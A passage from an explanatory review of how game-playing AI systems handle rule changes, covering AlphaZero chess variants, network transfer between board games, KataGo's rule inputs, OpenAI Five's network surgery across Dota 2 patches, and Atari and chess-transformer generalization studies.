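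People played one of these variants, chess without castling, at a tournament in Chennai in January 2020, and 89% of the games were decisive. In one game, a player rated 2477 made a natural developing move with his knight on the fourth turn. AlphaZero's analysis favored keeping that square free for a pawn, which would help shelter a king that could not castle. The player's opponent, Gukesh, later missed a good moment to start walking his own king to safety. The games were fast, so not every mistake came from the new rule, but both players were following habits from standard chess.

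Tomašev and colleagues didn't have to redesign AlphaZero for any of these variants, but they trained a new network for each one. It's unclear whether they needed to, because they don't report how the standard network would have played the variants, either immediately or after more training. They also had no outside opponents to measure the new networks against, so they relied partly on Kramnik's judgement and assumed that the networks were about equally strong.

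### Reusing a trained network

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks trained on one game or variant could be transferred to another, using other board games. The Ludii system always gave the simulator the correct rules, so any problems had to come from the network.

A network can't move to a bigger board if it has separate weights for every square. The researchers' network instead applied the same three-by-three filters all over the board, and averaged across the board to produce a single value. They also had to match the old game's inputs with the new game's. Ludii encodes every game in a similar way, so a grid showing the first player's pieces in one game usually has a counterpart in another. If a piece had no counterpart with the same name, their program chose the piece with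 the most similar written rules.

The researchers trained each network for 20 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs). They then transferred it to a new game, where it played, usually over 300 games, against a network trained on that game for 20 hours. Next, they trained the transferred network on the new game for another 20 hours and repeated the match. In the table, 50% means the two networks were equal.

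| Trained on | Moved to | Score at once | After 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 | misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Hex, 19×19 | misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 3% |
| Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 40% |
| Breakthrough, square board | Breakthrough, hexagonal board | 1% | 55% |
| Minishogi | shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 6% |

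In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. In misère Hex, the player who connects them loses. The old network's values were therefore nearly the reverse of the correct ones, and it lost every game even though the simulator had the new goal and the search ran 800 simulations per move. Reversing the goal also did the most harm in the counter game. After 20 more hours of training, however, the Hex network won almost every game, so most of what it had learned about connections was evidently still useful.

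The perfect score on the larger Hex board should be discounted somewhat because games on large boards take longer, so the opponent had completed less training in its 20 hours. The 98% should be discounted too, because by then the transferred network had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for only 20. The result shows that an old network can be a good starting point for somebody who already has one, but not that 40 hours of training on misère Hex alone would have worked less well.

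Small changes of the same type could also have very different effects. In Broken Line, a game about making diagonal lines, raising the winning length from five to six on a square board left the score at 50%, but raising it from three to four on a hexagonal board cut it to 6%. (The 50% may include many draws.)

Sometimes the old weights did lasting harm, which researchers call negative transfer. Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal connections, and networks trained on it often remained far behind in ordinary Hex after 20 extra hours of training. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may differ too much, or that the values start out badly wrong because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. A bad starting policy can also generate bad practice games. To test this, they reset the networks' last layers before the extra training, but this made little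 difference overall. When a rule changes, continuing from the old network is therefore usually worth trying, with a network trained from scratch for comparison.

### Rules as inputs

Another approach is to train one network on many rule sets from the start. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, surrounding territory and capturing stones. The rules vary between countries. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* shows that a needless move inside one's own territory loses a point under Japanese rules but not under Chinese rules. White also receives points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. If Black is seven points ahead before komi, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with a komi of 7.5. AlphaZero's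 Go network had inputs only for the stones and the player's colour, so it had to give the position the same value in both cases, even though the correct values are opposite.

KataGo removes this ambiguity in a few steps:

1. Before each training game, the program picks the settings, including the board size, the komi and the rules on scoring, repetition and suicide (a move that removes the player's own stones).
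2. The simulator applies these settings throughout the game and in every search.
3. The network receives the position as a set of grids and the settings as a short list of numbers. Its first layer turns those numbers into amounts that it adds at every point of the board, so they can affect everything that the later layers compute.
4. After the game, the program scores the result under the same settings and adjusts the weights.

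The network therefore trains on similar positions with different settings and different results, and it can reduce its errors only by using the settings. It handles board size like the networks in the experiments by Soemers and colleagues, applying the same filters everywhere and averaging over the whole board. Users can change the komi or switch from Japanese to Chinese rules without editing or retraining the program.

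Wu reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier AlphaZero-style program, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that this training took 513 GPU-days and that later, stronger KataGo networks took over 15,000. Neither figure shows how much of the compute went to covering many rule sets, since nobody trained an otherwise identical network on just one.

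### Inside and outside the training range

KataGo's current rules page covers rectangular boards, several rules on repetition, territory and area scoring, suicide, and the "button", a half-point bonus for the first player to pass. It excludes one combination, the button with territory scoring. According to the page, the existing network would handle some rules outside the list, such as a ban on a repeating pattern in which a player gives up two stones and takes one back. This prediction seems reasonable for a rule that rarely matters, but the page gives no test results. Capture Go, a version for beginners in which the first player to capture a stone wins, is a much larger change. KataGo has no setting for that goal, and the network never trained for it.

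A rule can change even within a rule set that KataGo already supports. Around the start of 2021, its developer corrected the program's handling of double ko, where two separate places on the board each allow players to capture back and forth, because it did not match Japanese rules. According to the page, networks trained before the correction may misjudge these positions even in the updated program, so users need both a new program and a new network. "Japanese rules" was already a setting, but the old network had learned it from games played under the old definition.

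Training over a range of rules therefore makes a program robust within that range, but how well it plays outside the range depends on what the network learned. Suppose a network for the counter game receives the maximum take as an input and trains with limits of three, four and five. It might learn to leave a number of counters divisible by the limit plus one, or it might learn a separate pattern for each limit. It would play perfectly under all three limits either way, and only testing it with a new limit, such as six, could show which it had learned.

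*MetaOthello* (2026) builds such comparisons into its experiments by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mixtures of Othello variants. In Othello, a player traps a line of enemy pieces and flips them. One variant flips only the two outermost pieces of the line. Another changes the starting position and the legal moves, and removes trapped pieces instead of flipping them. A third keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the names of the squares, which helps distinguish learning the game's structure from learning the names.

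*The Othello AI Arena* (2025) instead gives programs a limited time to adapt to unfamiliar boards. One change keeps the board and its blocked squares the same but lets captures jump over those squares. A human participant began with the old strategy but worked out within two games that the new version was closer to ordinary Othello. This observation covers only one person and is not a measured comparison with the programs.

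## OpenAI Five and the updates to Dota 2

Each of DeepMind's nine kinds of chess kept the same rules throughout training. Commercial video games change more often, because publishers release updates, or patches, that add new content and alter existing content. OpenAI spent ten months in 2018 and 2019 training a program to play one such game, Dota 2. During that time the game's publisher, Valve, released three major new versions.

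### A program without search

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. Games last about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

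*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a neural network with about 159 million weights. Five copies of it control the team's five heroes. Seven to eight times a second, each copy receives some 16,000 values describing what its team can see and chooses among thousands of possible actions. Most of the weights belong to a memory that carries information from one moment to the next. The network learned through self-play, with a fifth of its games against older versions of itself. It received rewards for winning and for intermediate steps such as collecting gold and destroying towers. The developers chose these rewards using their knowledge of the game and adjusted them slightly when Valve changed the rules.

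Unlike AlphaZero, OpenAI Five did not search, as OpenAI explained when it introduced the program. The game software enforced Valve's new rules immediately, but the program could not use them to look ahead. Its strategy was encoded in its weights and in a few hand-written scripts, which bought items, chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and steered the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

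OpenAI Five only played a restricted version of Dota 2. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and the team left out a few items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once. Its human opponents played under the same restrictions, although professionals normally prepare for all 117 heroes.

### Where the changes came from

Valve made only some of the changes. OpenAI's team also added parts of the game it had initially left out, and kept improving the network and its inputs. The table shows some of the changes that Berner and colleagues list. "Rules" here means the rules of the game as the program played it.

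| Date | Change | Made by | What it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2018 | version 7.19, with new items and abilities | Valve | rules |
| 18 August 2018 | one courier per team | OpenAI | rules |
| 26 August 2018 | memory twice as large | OpenAI | network |
| 27 September 2018 | more heroes | OpenAI | rules |
| 24 October 2018 | timers for monsters and power-ups | OpenAI | inputs |
| 28 November 2018 | an item called Divine Rapier | OpenAI | rules |
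| 14 December 2018 | network decides when to pay to revive a hero | OpenAI | actions |
| 20 December 2018 | version 7.20, with new items and a changed map | Valve | rules |
| 5 April 2019 | version 7.21, with new items and abilities | Valve | rules |

Three of the 15 dates in the full list mark new versions of Dota 2 from Valve, so most of the adaptation work came from OpenAI's own changes.

The courier change shows how much a seemingly minor rule can matter. Previously, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), constant deliveries of healing items let the heroes keep attacking when they would normally have to retreat, and the program built its whole style around this. OpenAI then switched to a single courier that could be killed. Within six days, OpenAI Five had lost two games to top players at The International, Dota 2's main tournament.

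OpenAI did not blame the courier for the losses. It is impossible to tell from these games whether the courier caused them, because the opponents were much stronger than in earlier matches and the program had also just moved to version 7.19. In October, after more training, the program won all three games against another professional team on that version.

### Enlarging a trained network

A new item or a new kind of information requires new inputs, so the old weights no longer fit the network. Training a new network from scratch, the usual response, would have taken months each time. The team instead altered the trained network to accept the new inputs while behaving exactly as before at first, a procedure it called surgery.

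Let *E*(*s*) be the inputs that the old program extracts from a game situation *s*, and let *F* be the old network, which turns those inputs into probabilities for each action. If *E*′ and *F*′ are the new versions, surgery aims for

*F*′(*E*′(*s*)) = *F*(*E*(*s*)) for every situation *s*.

The timers added in October 2018 are a simple case. They gave the network the time until certain monsters and power-ups would next appear. The game already worked this way, so only the program's information changed. The process went roughly as follows:

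1. The programmers add the timers to the list of inputs.
2. They give each new input a weight of zero. Suppose one unit in the network has inputs of 0.5 and 2, with weights of 3 and −1. Its total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. If a timer now adds an input of 0.8 with a weight of 0, the total is still −0.5, and so is everything computed from it.
3. They alter the stored older versions in the same way, because the program still needs them as opponents.
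4. For several hours the program plays without changing its weights. Meanwhile, the training software rebuilds its running averages of recent adjustments, which it uses to decide how far to move each weight.
5. Learning resumes. The signal for adjusting a weight is the error signal at its unit multiplied by the input, so a weight of zero can still change as long as the timer's value isn't zero. If the weight rises to 0.1, the timer adds 0.08 to the total.

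Adding units inside the network takes more care. If all the weights into and out of a new unit were zero, neither set would receive a training signal and the unit would never learn. The team therefore gave the incoming weights random values and set only the outgoing ones to zero. The new unit has no effect on the next layer at first, but it can gain one through training.

This doesn't work for the memory, whose units feed back into one another. When the team doubled the memory's size, it gave the new weights small random values, as large as possible without noticeably weakening the program. The new network therefore only approximately matched the old one.

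Surgery could also split part of the network in two. Players place wards to reveal areas of the map, and the program often seemed to drop them in the direction it was walking. OpenAI (2018) suspected the cause was that one output chose the location for both walking and placing wards. The team made two copies of that output with the same weights, so that training could adjust each one separately.

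In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated part of this work. Their software traces which weights each input affects, compares the old and new networks, and identifies the weights that can be copied. When they added 12 inputs per hero to the network from the final match, the software carried over 98.68% of the weights. They don't report how well the resulting network played.

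### Phasing in new rules

Setting the weights for a new item to zero preserves the function the network computes, so the item doesn't disrupt play. But the network also keeps playing as it did before, without responding to the item, until further training changes those weights.

The team found that switching to a new version of Dota 2 all at once was relatively stable. The old policy played well enough under the new rules to adapt smoothly. The team still introduced changes gradually where it could, raising the share of training games that used them from none to all. If the program's skill fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly.

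Buyback shows why this helped. A player whose hero has died can pay gold to bring it back immediately, and a script originally decided when to do so. When the team handed the decision to the network in every game at once, the network chose less well than the script had. Both sides then misused buyback in every training game, so the program changed its wider strategy to suit such games. This damaged skills that were still correct and made the program much weaker overall.

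Valve's updates may have caused less trouble because the network received many of the game's quantities as inputs. If an update made a hero faster or its attacks stronger, the network received the new speed or damage. The team also randomly varied the heroes' starting strength, speed and armor during training, a limited version of KataGo's training on many rule sets. But the network recognised abilities and items partly by name, and a name stays the same when the ability changes. Version 7.20 changed the abilities of a hero called Lich so much that OpenAI dropped him, reducing the pool from 18 heroes to 17.

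It's hard to tell how much skill OpenAI Five lost immediately after an update, before it had trained on the new version. Berner and colleagues plot its rating throughout training, but they calculated every rating on the final version of the game, which puts older networks at a disadvantage. In January 2019, OpenAI Five beat the professional team SG Esports twice on version 7.19 and twice on version 7.20, but by then it had been training on 7.20 for almost four weeks.

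New heroes took longer to learn. In small experiments, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but those experiments covered only the early stages of learning. When OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the system's play with the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of human players but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the final match.

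An OpenAI team member wrote, in a Reddit question-and-answer session hosted by a colleague, nadipity, that surgery had often failed without any error message, and the program had simply started behaving strangely. The method also made it difficult to remove anything from the network, so the team kept obsolete inputs and fixed them at constant values. A set of 128 numbers left over from an abandoned experiment was harming the program's play. Setting them all to zero gave the program a win rate of about 55% against its unaltered version, though the team never found out why zero worked so well.

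### Starting again with Rerun

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It had moved to the then-current version of Dota 2, 7.21d, only eight days earlier.

The team then tested whether the surgery had been worthwhile by training a new network, called Rerun, from random weights on the final version of the game, with the final network design and no surgery. Training ran from 18 May to 12 July 2019. (One passage in the paper gives 12 June as the end date, but the paper also says training took two months.) The compute figures below are in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. They cover only adjusting the weights, which accounted for about 30% of the total financial cost.

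| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computing cost | 770 | 150 |
| Games won against the other | under 2% | over 98% |

Rerun played much better than OpenAI Five and took about a fifth as much compute to train. The team did not know the final rules and design from the start. If it had, surgery would have been a waste, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge. Rerun also benefited from what the team had learned over ten months about how to train the network.

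For a fairer comparison, "Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" estimates how much time and computing the project would have needed if training had restarted after every change. Twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten. By the same reasoning, they would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, about four times as much as the original run. These figures exaggerate the savings from not restarting, because nobody would have trained every intermediate version to championship strength. The OpenAI team says it would probably have made fewer changes.

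The original run took about five times as long as Rerun and used about five times as much computing. Surgery therefore saves time and computing if the alternative is more than about five full training runs. For Valve's three major versions alone, an initial run and three restarts would have used about 600 petaflop/s-days, less than the original run. This assumes that each run would have been as efficient as Rerun, which is optimistic. Even then, a restart would have taken two months, so one begun eight days before a match would not have finished in time. The clearest advantage of surgery was that the team always had a strong program ready to play.

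Surgery may also have left OpenAI Five permanently weaker, but this is less certain. Berner and colleagues report that its skill levelled off below Rerun's, which would fit the negative transfer that Soemers and colleagues found in some board games. But Rerun had better training settings from the start and spent all its training on the version used for the comparison, while OpenAI Five had spent less than three weeks on it. There was only one full run of each kind, so nobody can separate these explanations.

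The gradual route worked better for one item, Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when the hero carrying it dies, so the enemy can take it. In Rerun, which had the item from the beginning, the program's skill started to fall as it began using the Rapier. The team repeated the experiment with the item banned, and skill kept rising. The original run did not have this problem. It had received Divine Rapier only after five months, when the heroes already shared all their rewards equally. The team suspects that the item made rewards too unpredictable for a network at an earlier stage of training.

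From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Players on Reddit asked the team to keep it online. The team replied that the program would need more training after each new patch, or it would fall a little further behind every time. Valve had already been supplying frozen copies of the game so the rules wouldn't change while the team worked. OpenAI shut the program down on 22 April.

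## Atari games made easier

Valve designed its updates to Dota 2 for human players, so they were poor tests of exactly what OpenAI Five had learned. Researchers who want to change one thing at a time often use games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. The Arcade Learning Environment, free software from 2013, runs dozens of these games. A learning program receives the screen image and the score and chooses joystick actions. Most of these programs aren't given the rules, so they don't search, and they aren't told when a rule changes.

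DeepMind's DQN, from 2015, learned to play many Atari games with a single design. Its network estimates how many points each action will eventually bring, and the program picks the action with the highest estimate. These estimates come from practice on one version of the game.

### Breakout with a wall in the way

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns the game's causes and effects instead of a policy. Each schema is a small rule that predicts one result in the next moment if all its conditions hold now. Several schemas can predict the same result, and any one of them is enough. To act, the system picks a reward that seems within reach and works backwards through the schemas to find actions that lead to it.

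The system searches using rules it has learned for itself. A new wall or a raised paddle gives it a different position to search from, but its schemas are still correct. The researchers trained the system on a small version of Breakout and tested it on new layouts without further training. They compared it with A3C, a reinforcement learning method from DeepMind.

| Layout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object data | Schema Networks |
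|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Schema Networks averaged 36.3 on standard Breakout, so the higher paddle and the wall barely lowered its score. The paper doesn't give A3C's score on the standard game, so there is no way to tell how much the changes lowered it. A3C had also trained for only 200,000 frames (single screen images), which is less than an hour of play at 60 frames a second.

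The researchers also helped Schema Networks by giving it a list of objects with their types and positions, so it didn't have to find the ball in a picture. The game had no randomness. A3C received similar information in one version of the test and still did much worse, so the list alone doesn't explain the difference. Kansky and colleagues write that humans have no trouble with such variations, but they didn't test any humans.

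### The console's own settings

Many Atari games came with several modes and difficulty levels. Their designers created these to entertain people, without learning programs in mind, so the changes weren't chosen to make a point about AI. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (*Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, 2018) trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default settings of four games and then tested it on nine other settings. For comparison, they also trained new networks on those nine settings. The table shows five of them.

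| Game | Changed setting | Default game | Changed game, at once | New network trained on the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | some cars speed up and slow down | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway | more and faster traffic, including buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout | bricks stay invisible until the ball hits them | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders | shields slide from side to side | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 |
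| Hero | play starts at level 5 | 9,034.4 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. Moving up while avoiding cars works in every mode, but DQN had evidently learned a narrower strategy. In the mode with faster traffic it scored 0.2, while repeating the best single action throughout would have scored 5.0.

The researchers also tested copies of the network saved every 500,000 frames. In the two Freeway settings with faster traffic, scores first rose and then fell as training on the default game continued. What the network learned early also worked in faster traffic, but its later adjustments suited only the default traffic. This is overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on others.

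Two standard remedies are to penalise large weights and to switch off random units during training. With both, DQN's score in the faster traffic rose from 0.2 to 5.8, but its score with invisible bricks fell from 43.4 to 31.0. The remedies helped more when the network was trained further on the changed game. A network first trained with them on the default game scored 25.4 after 50 million frames in the faster traffic, while a new network scored only 7.5 after 100 million. The old weights were a poor policy for the changed game but a good starting point for training, as they were for the network moved from Hex to misère Hex.

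Most of these settings make the game harder, so a person's score might fall too. Comparing the old networks with new ones partly controls for this. In Space Invaders with sliding shields, a new network scored slightly higher than in the default game, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the old network's fall to 258.9. In Hero, even the new network scored far lower than in the default game, so difficulty may explain much of the drop.

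### Changing a game through its memory

When a program fails at an easier version of its game, added difficulty can't explain the failure. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of altered Atari games, many of them easier than the originals. The publishers never released the games' code, so the researchers changed the games' memory while they were running.

An Atari game stores its current state, such as the positions and colours of objects, as numbers in memory cells. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, so writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Finding the right cell can be hard. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, cells 21 and 50 both contain the height of the enemy's paddle. Writing a new number into cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing one into cell 50 has no effect, because the game doesn't use that number and replaces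 it a moment later.

One of the altered games, Lazy Enemy, freezes the enemy's paddle after each of its shots. The added code repeats these steps throughout the game:

1. It compares the ball's position with its previous position to see which way the ball is travelling.
2. If the ball is heading for the enemy, the code does nothing, and the enemy plays normally.
3. If the ball is heading for the learning program, the code writes the height at which the enemy hit the ball into cell 21, so the paddle can't move until the program returns the ball.

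This change should make Pong slightly easier, if anything, because the enemy starts moving toward the next ball later. In ordinary Pong, the enemy follows the ball up and down, so the two are usually at nearly the same height. A program can therefore return the ball by moving to either the ball's height or the enemy's. Both policies earn the same points, so nothing in training favours following the ball.

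Moving to the enemy's height is a shortcut because it relies on a cue that predicts the right action in the training game but doesn't make that action right. Suppose the enemy hits the ball at height 40 and the ball will reach the program's side at height 90. Normally the enemy follows the ball to about 90, and a program that relies on the enemy moves there too. If the enemy freezes at 40, the program waits at about 40 and misses.

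Delfosse and colleagues tested this with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. A Pong score is the player's points minus the enemy's and ranges from −21 to 21. PPO averaged 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 against the frozen enemy. When trained on the frozen version from the start, it averaged 18.1, so that version was no harder to learn.

A common way to inspect a network is to highlight the parts of the picture that most affect its choice. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. They show that the enemy's paddle matters but not how the network uses it, which only a change to the game could reveal.

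### Six programs and 128 people

A year later, many of the same researchers used HackAtari for a larger study with human players, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). They focused on simplifications, by which they mean changes that leave people's scores at least as high as before.

They tested six programs that learn from the picture: DQN, three later relatives of it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, a DeepMind method from 2018 that uses a more complex network. Each had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. The researchers tested them on 17 games and 32 variations of those games without further training. (One passage gives 30 variations, but the paper lists 32.)

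The human part covered 15 games with one variation each. The researchers recruited players online and assigned each person one game. The players practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. They received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 for high scores. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis includes 128, or eight or nine per game, because the researchers removed players who had stopped trying or had technical problems. (The main text gives 134 in one place.)

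A change to a game can also change how many points are available, so the study subtracts the score of a player who chooses actions at random. If *M* and *R* are the player's score and the random score in the original game, and *M*′ and *R*′ are the same scores in the changed game, the performance change is

[(*M*′ − *R*′) − (*M* − *R*)] / |*M* − *R*|

A result of 0 means no change, −100% means the player does no better than random play, and +100% means its lead over random play has doubled. In this study, PPO scored 18 in ordinary Pong and −15 against the frozen enemy, while random play scored −20.6 in both. PPO's lead over random play fell from 38.6 to 5.6, a change of −85%.

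The table shows average scores before and after the change in nine of the 15 games.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | enemy freezes after each shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing | player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
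| Space Invaders | shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest | no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Bank Heist | two banks become police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA lost more than half of its lead over random play in 10 of the 15 games, and the other programs generally lost more. The human players improved in 13 games but did about 5% worse in Bank Heist and 37% worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. PPO did 98% worse in that maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the human players were tired by then, or that they had learned safe routes that didn't exist in the new maze, which would be a milder form of the programs' mistake.

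IMPALA's average score across all the changed games was still above human level. However, the human scores came from professional game testers playing the original games, because no professionals played the changed ones. The result therefore doesn't show that IMPALA coped with the changes as well as an expert would have.

The new colours in Breakout and Boxing leave the rules unchanged, as does a new wording of the rules of Nim. PPO still lost almost all of its performance in both Atari games, which suggests that its network relied on particular colours to find the objects.

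### Programs that start from objects

The researchers also tested programs that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the full picture. One version of PPO received simple masks that showed where the objects were but not their colours. It scored 259 in ordinary Breakout and 256 in the recoloured game. But its score fell from 8,425 to 0 in Kangaroo when the enemies were removed, so knowing where the objects were was not enough for it to play the changed game.

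SCoBots, which work from properties of objects and choose actions with a decision tree (a series of simple tests), held up best in this group, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Overall, though, the object-based programs lost heavily under most changes to how a game worked.

The frozen enemy in Pong is a partial exception. The version of PPO with simple masks fell only from 19 to 12, and another that saw the objects with the background removed fell from 18 to 12. Presumably both could still see the enemy's paddle and use the shortcut, but they evidently depended on it much less than ordinary PPO did. These results also make it less clear why ordinary PPO failed. A frozen paddle produces pictures that the network never saw in training, and unfamiliar pictures might make it play worse even without a shortcut. But Blüml and colleagues point to earlier work in which symbolic programs,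 whose policies people can read, also relied on the enemy's position. The shortcut is therefore the likelier explanation, though it may not be the only one.

### Easier for whom?

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to the top of the screen to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. She earns points for punching monkeys and for reaching the joey. The programs had learned to put fighting first, a policy that earns nothing when there are no monkeys.

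Removing the enemies from Kangaroo makes the game easier for a person who has read the description, because they know where to go and can now walk there safely. It may be harder for a program that learns only from the score, because there are fewer points to collect along the way, so it's misleading to call this version simpler without saying for whom. In the 2024 experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO from scratch on this version, and it still scored 0 after 10 million frames. A trained program's score of 0 here still shows that it never learned to rescue the joey.

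Ms. Pac-Man provides clearer evidence. In the same experiments, PPO scored 2,312 in the original maze and 456 in a different one, but a new network trained on the different maze scored 2,228. The second maze was about as easy to learn as the first, and the old network did badly there because its policy was specific to the original maze. The 2025 study does not make this comparison for its variations and relies on the human scores to show that they are not too hard.

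The choice of variations also favoured the human players. The researchers picked variations where most programs had done worse and where they expected people to do at least as well as before. That is a reasonable way to test whether the programs failed because the games were harder, but it can't show how often programs fail when a game becomes easier. In another version of Freeway, the cars stop at the edge of the screen. PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 in that version, and C51 and MDQN also improved. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, four of the six programs improved, and IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000. The human study included neither version.

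### What the human scores can show

The human players were beginners, so they had plenty of room to improve. They lost badly at ordinary Pong, averaging −15.2, while the professional testers had averaged 14.6. Against the frozen enemy they averaged −12.2, a gain of 55% under the formula. PPO fell 85%, to −15, which was only about three points below them. In Boxing, the human average rose from −2.8 to −0.9, still below random play, which scores slightly above zero in both versions.

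Comparing the raw scores avoids this problem. IMPALA and PPO each outscored the human beginners in 12 of the 15 original games. After one change, IMPALA outscored them in five games and PPO in only two. This drop supports the study's main claim better than the percentages do.

Practice may explain part of the human gains. Everybody played the changed version last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the original, and no comparison group kept playing the original for a third session. The players could also learn during their 15 minutes on the changed game, while the programs' weights stayed fixed. The human scores are therefore not quite zero-shot performance. With so few players per game, many of the gains are uncertain as well. The 95% confidence intervals for the two versions are fully separate in only six of the 13 games in which people improved. (A comparison of each person's two scores might give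 a clearer result.)

The human players may also have known about the changes in advance. The paper reproduces the page that Freeway players saw before starting, which states that all cars are stopped. But the consent form mentions "unknown changes", and the researchers later asked players what they thought had changed. If the other games had similar pages, people had a description of each change that the programs lacked. Reading that the cars have stopped is an advantage over a program that may have learned to wait for them to pass.

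The paper's title is also broader than its experiments. Blüml and colleagues mention programs that learn a model of a game and plan with it, but they tested none. Every program in their main comparison acted without search and had trained on a single version of each game. In 2017, Schema Networks handled new layouts by searching with learned rules, though only in Breakout and with the objects supplied. KataGo trained on many rule sets from the start. The study therefore doesn't show how an Atari program would do if it planned with a learned model or had trained on many versions of a game.

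## A network trained on millions of standard chess positions

Some chess networks learn by imitating a strong engine, which has supplied a good move for every position in their training data. Like the Atari programs, they act without search and are not given the rules, but they learn from much better examples.

### Copying Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built the dataset for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. They removed repeated positions and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which took about 1.5 seconds for a typical position with about 30 legal moves. This produced about 528 million positions, each with the move that Stockfish rated highest.

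In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million weights on millions of standard chess positions. They first removed the 0.43% of positions that can only arise after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens, so they could later test the network on a kind of position missing from its training data.

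The network receives a position as 77 characters, which describe the 64 squares and a few facts such as whose turn it is. It returns a probability for each of 1,968 moves, a list that covers every move that could be legal in some position. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

−log *P*(*a*\*)

where *a*\* is Stockfish's move. If the network gives that move a probability of 20%, the penalty is 1.61, and at 80% it is only 0.22. In a game, the network simply plays its most probable move.

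The training data doesn't include a statement of the rules. But Stockfish's move is always legal and the network's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability it gives to an illegal move is unavailable for Stockfish's move. The network therefore learns to avoid illegal moves as a side effect of copying good ones.

The main networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained instead estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and ordinary code supplied the list of legal moves. When the researchers let such a network choose from all 1,968 moves, its choice was legal in only 0.5% of test positions, because its training had never covered illegal moves. With the list, their largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Transformers have since also improved engines that search. Monroe (2026) reports in *Chessformer* that one added over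 100 Elo points to the engine Leela Chess Zero, which went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros and colleagues tested separately whether the network's moves on unfamiliar boards stay legal and whether they stay good. They let the network choose illegal moves, and they judged quality partly by how often its moves matched Stockfish's first choice.

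| Boards | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
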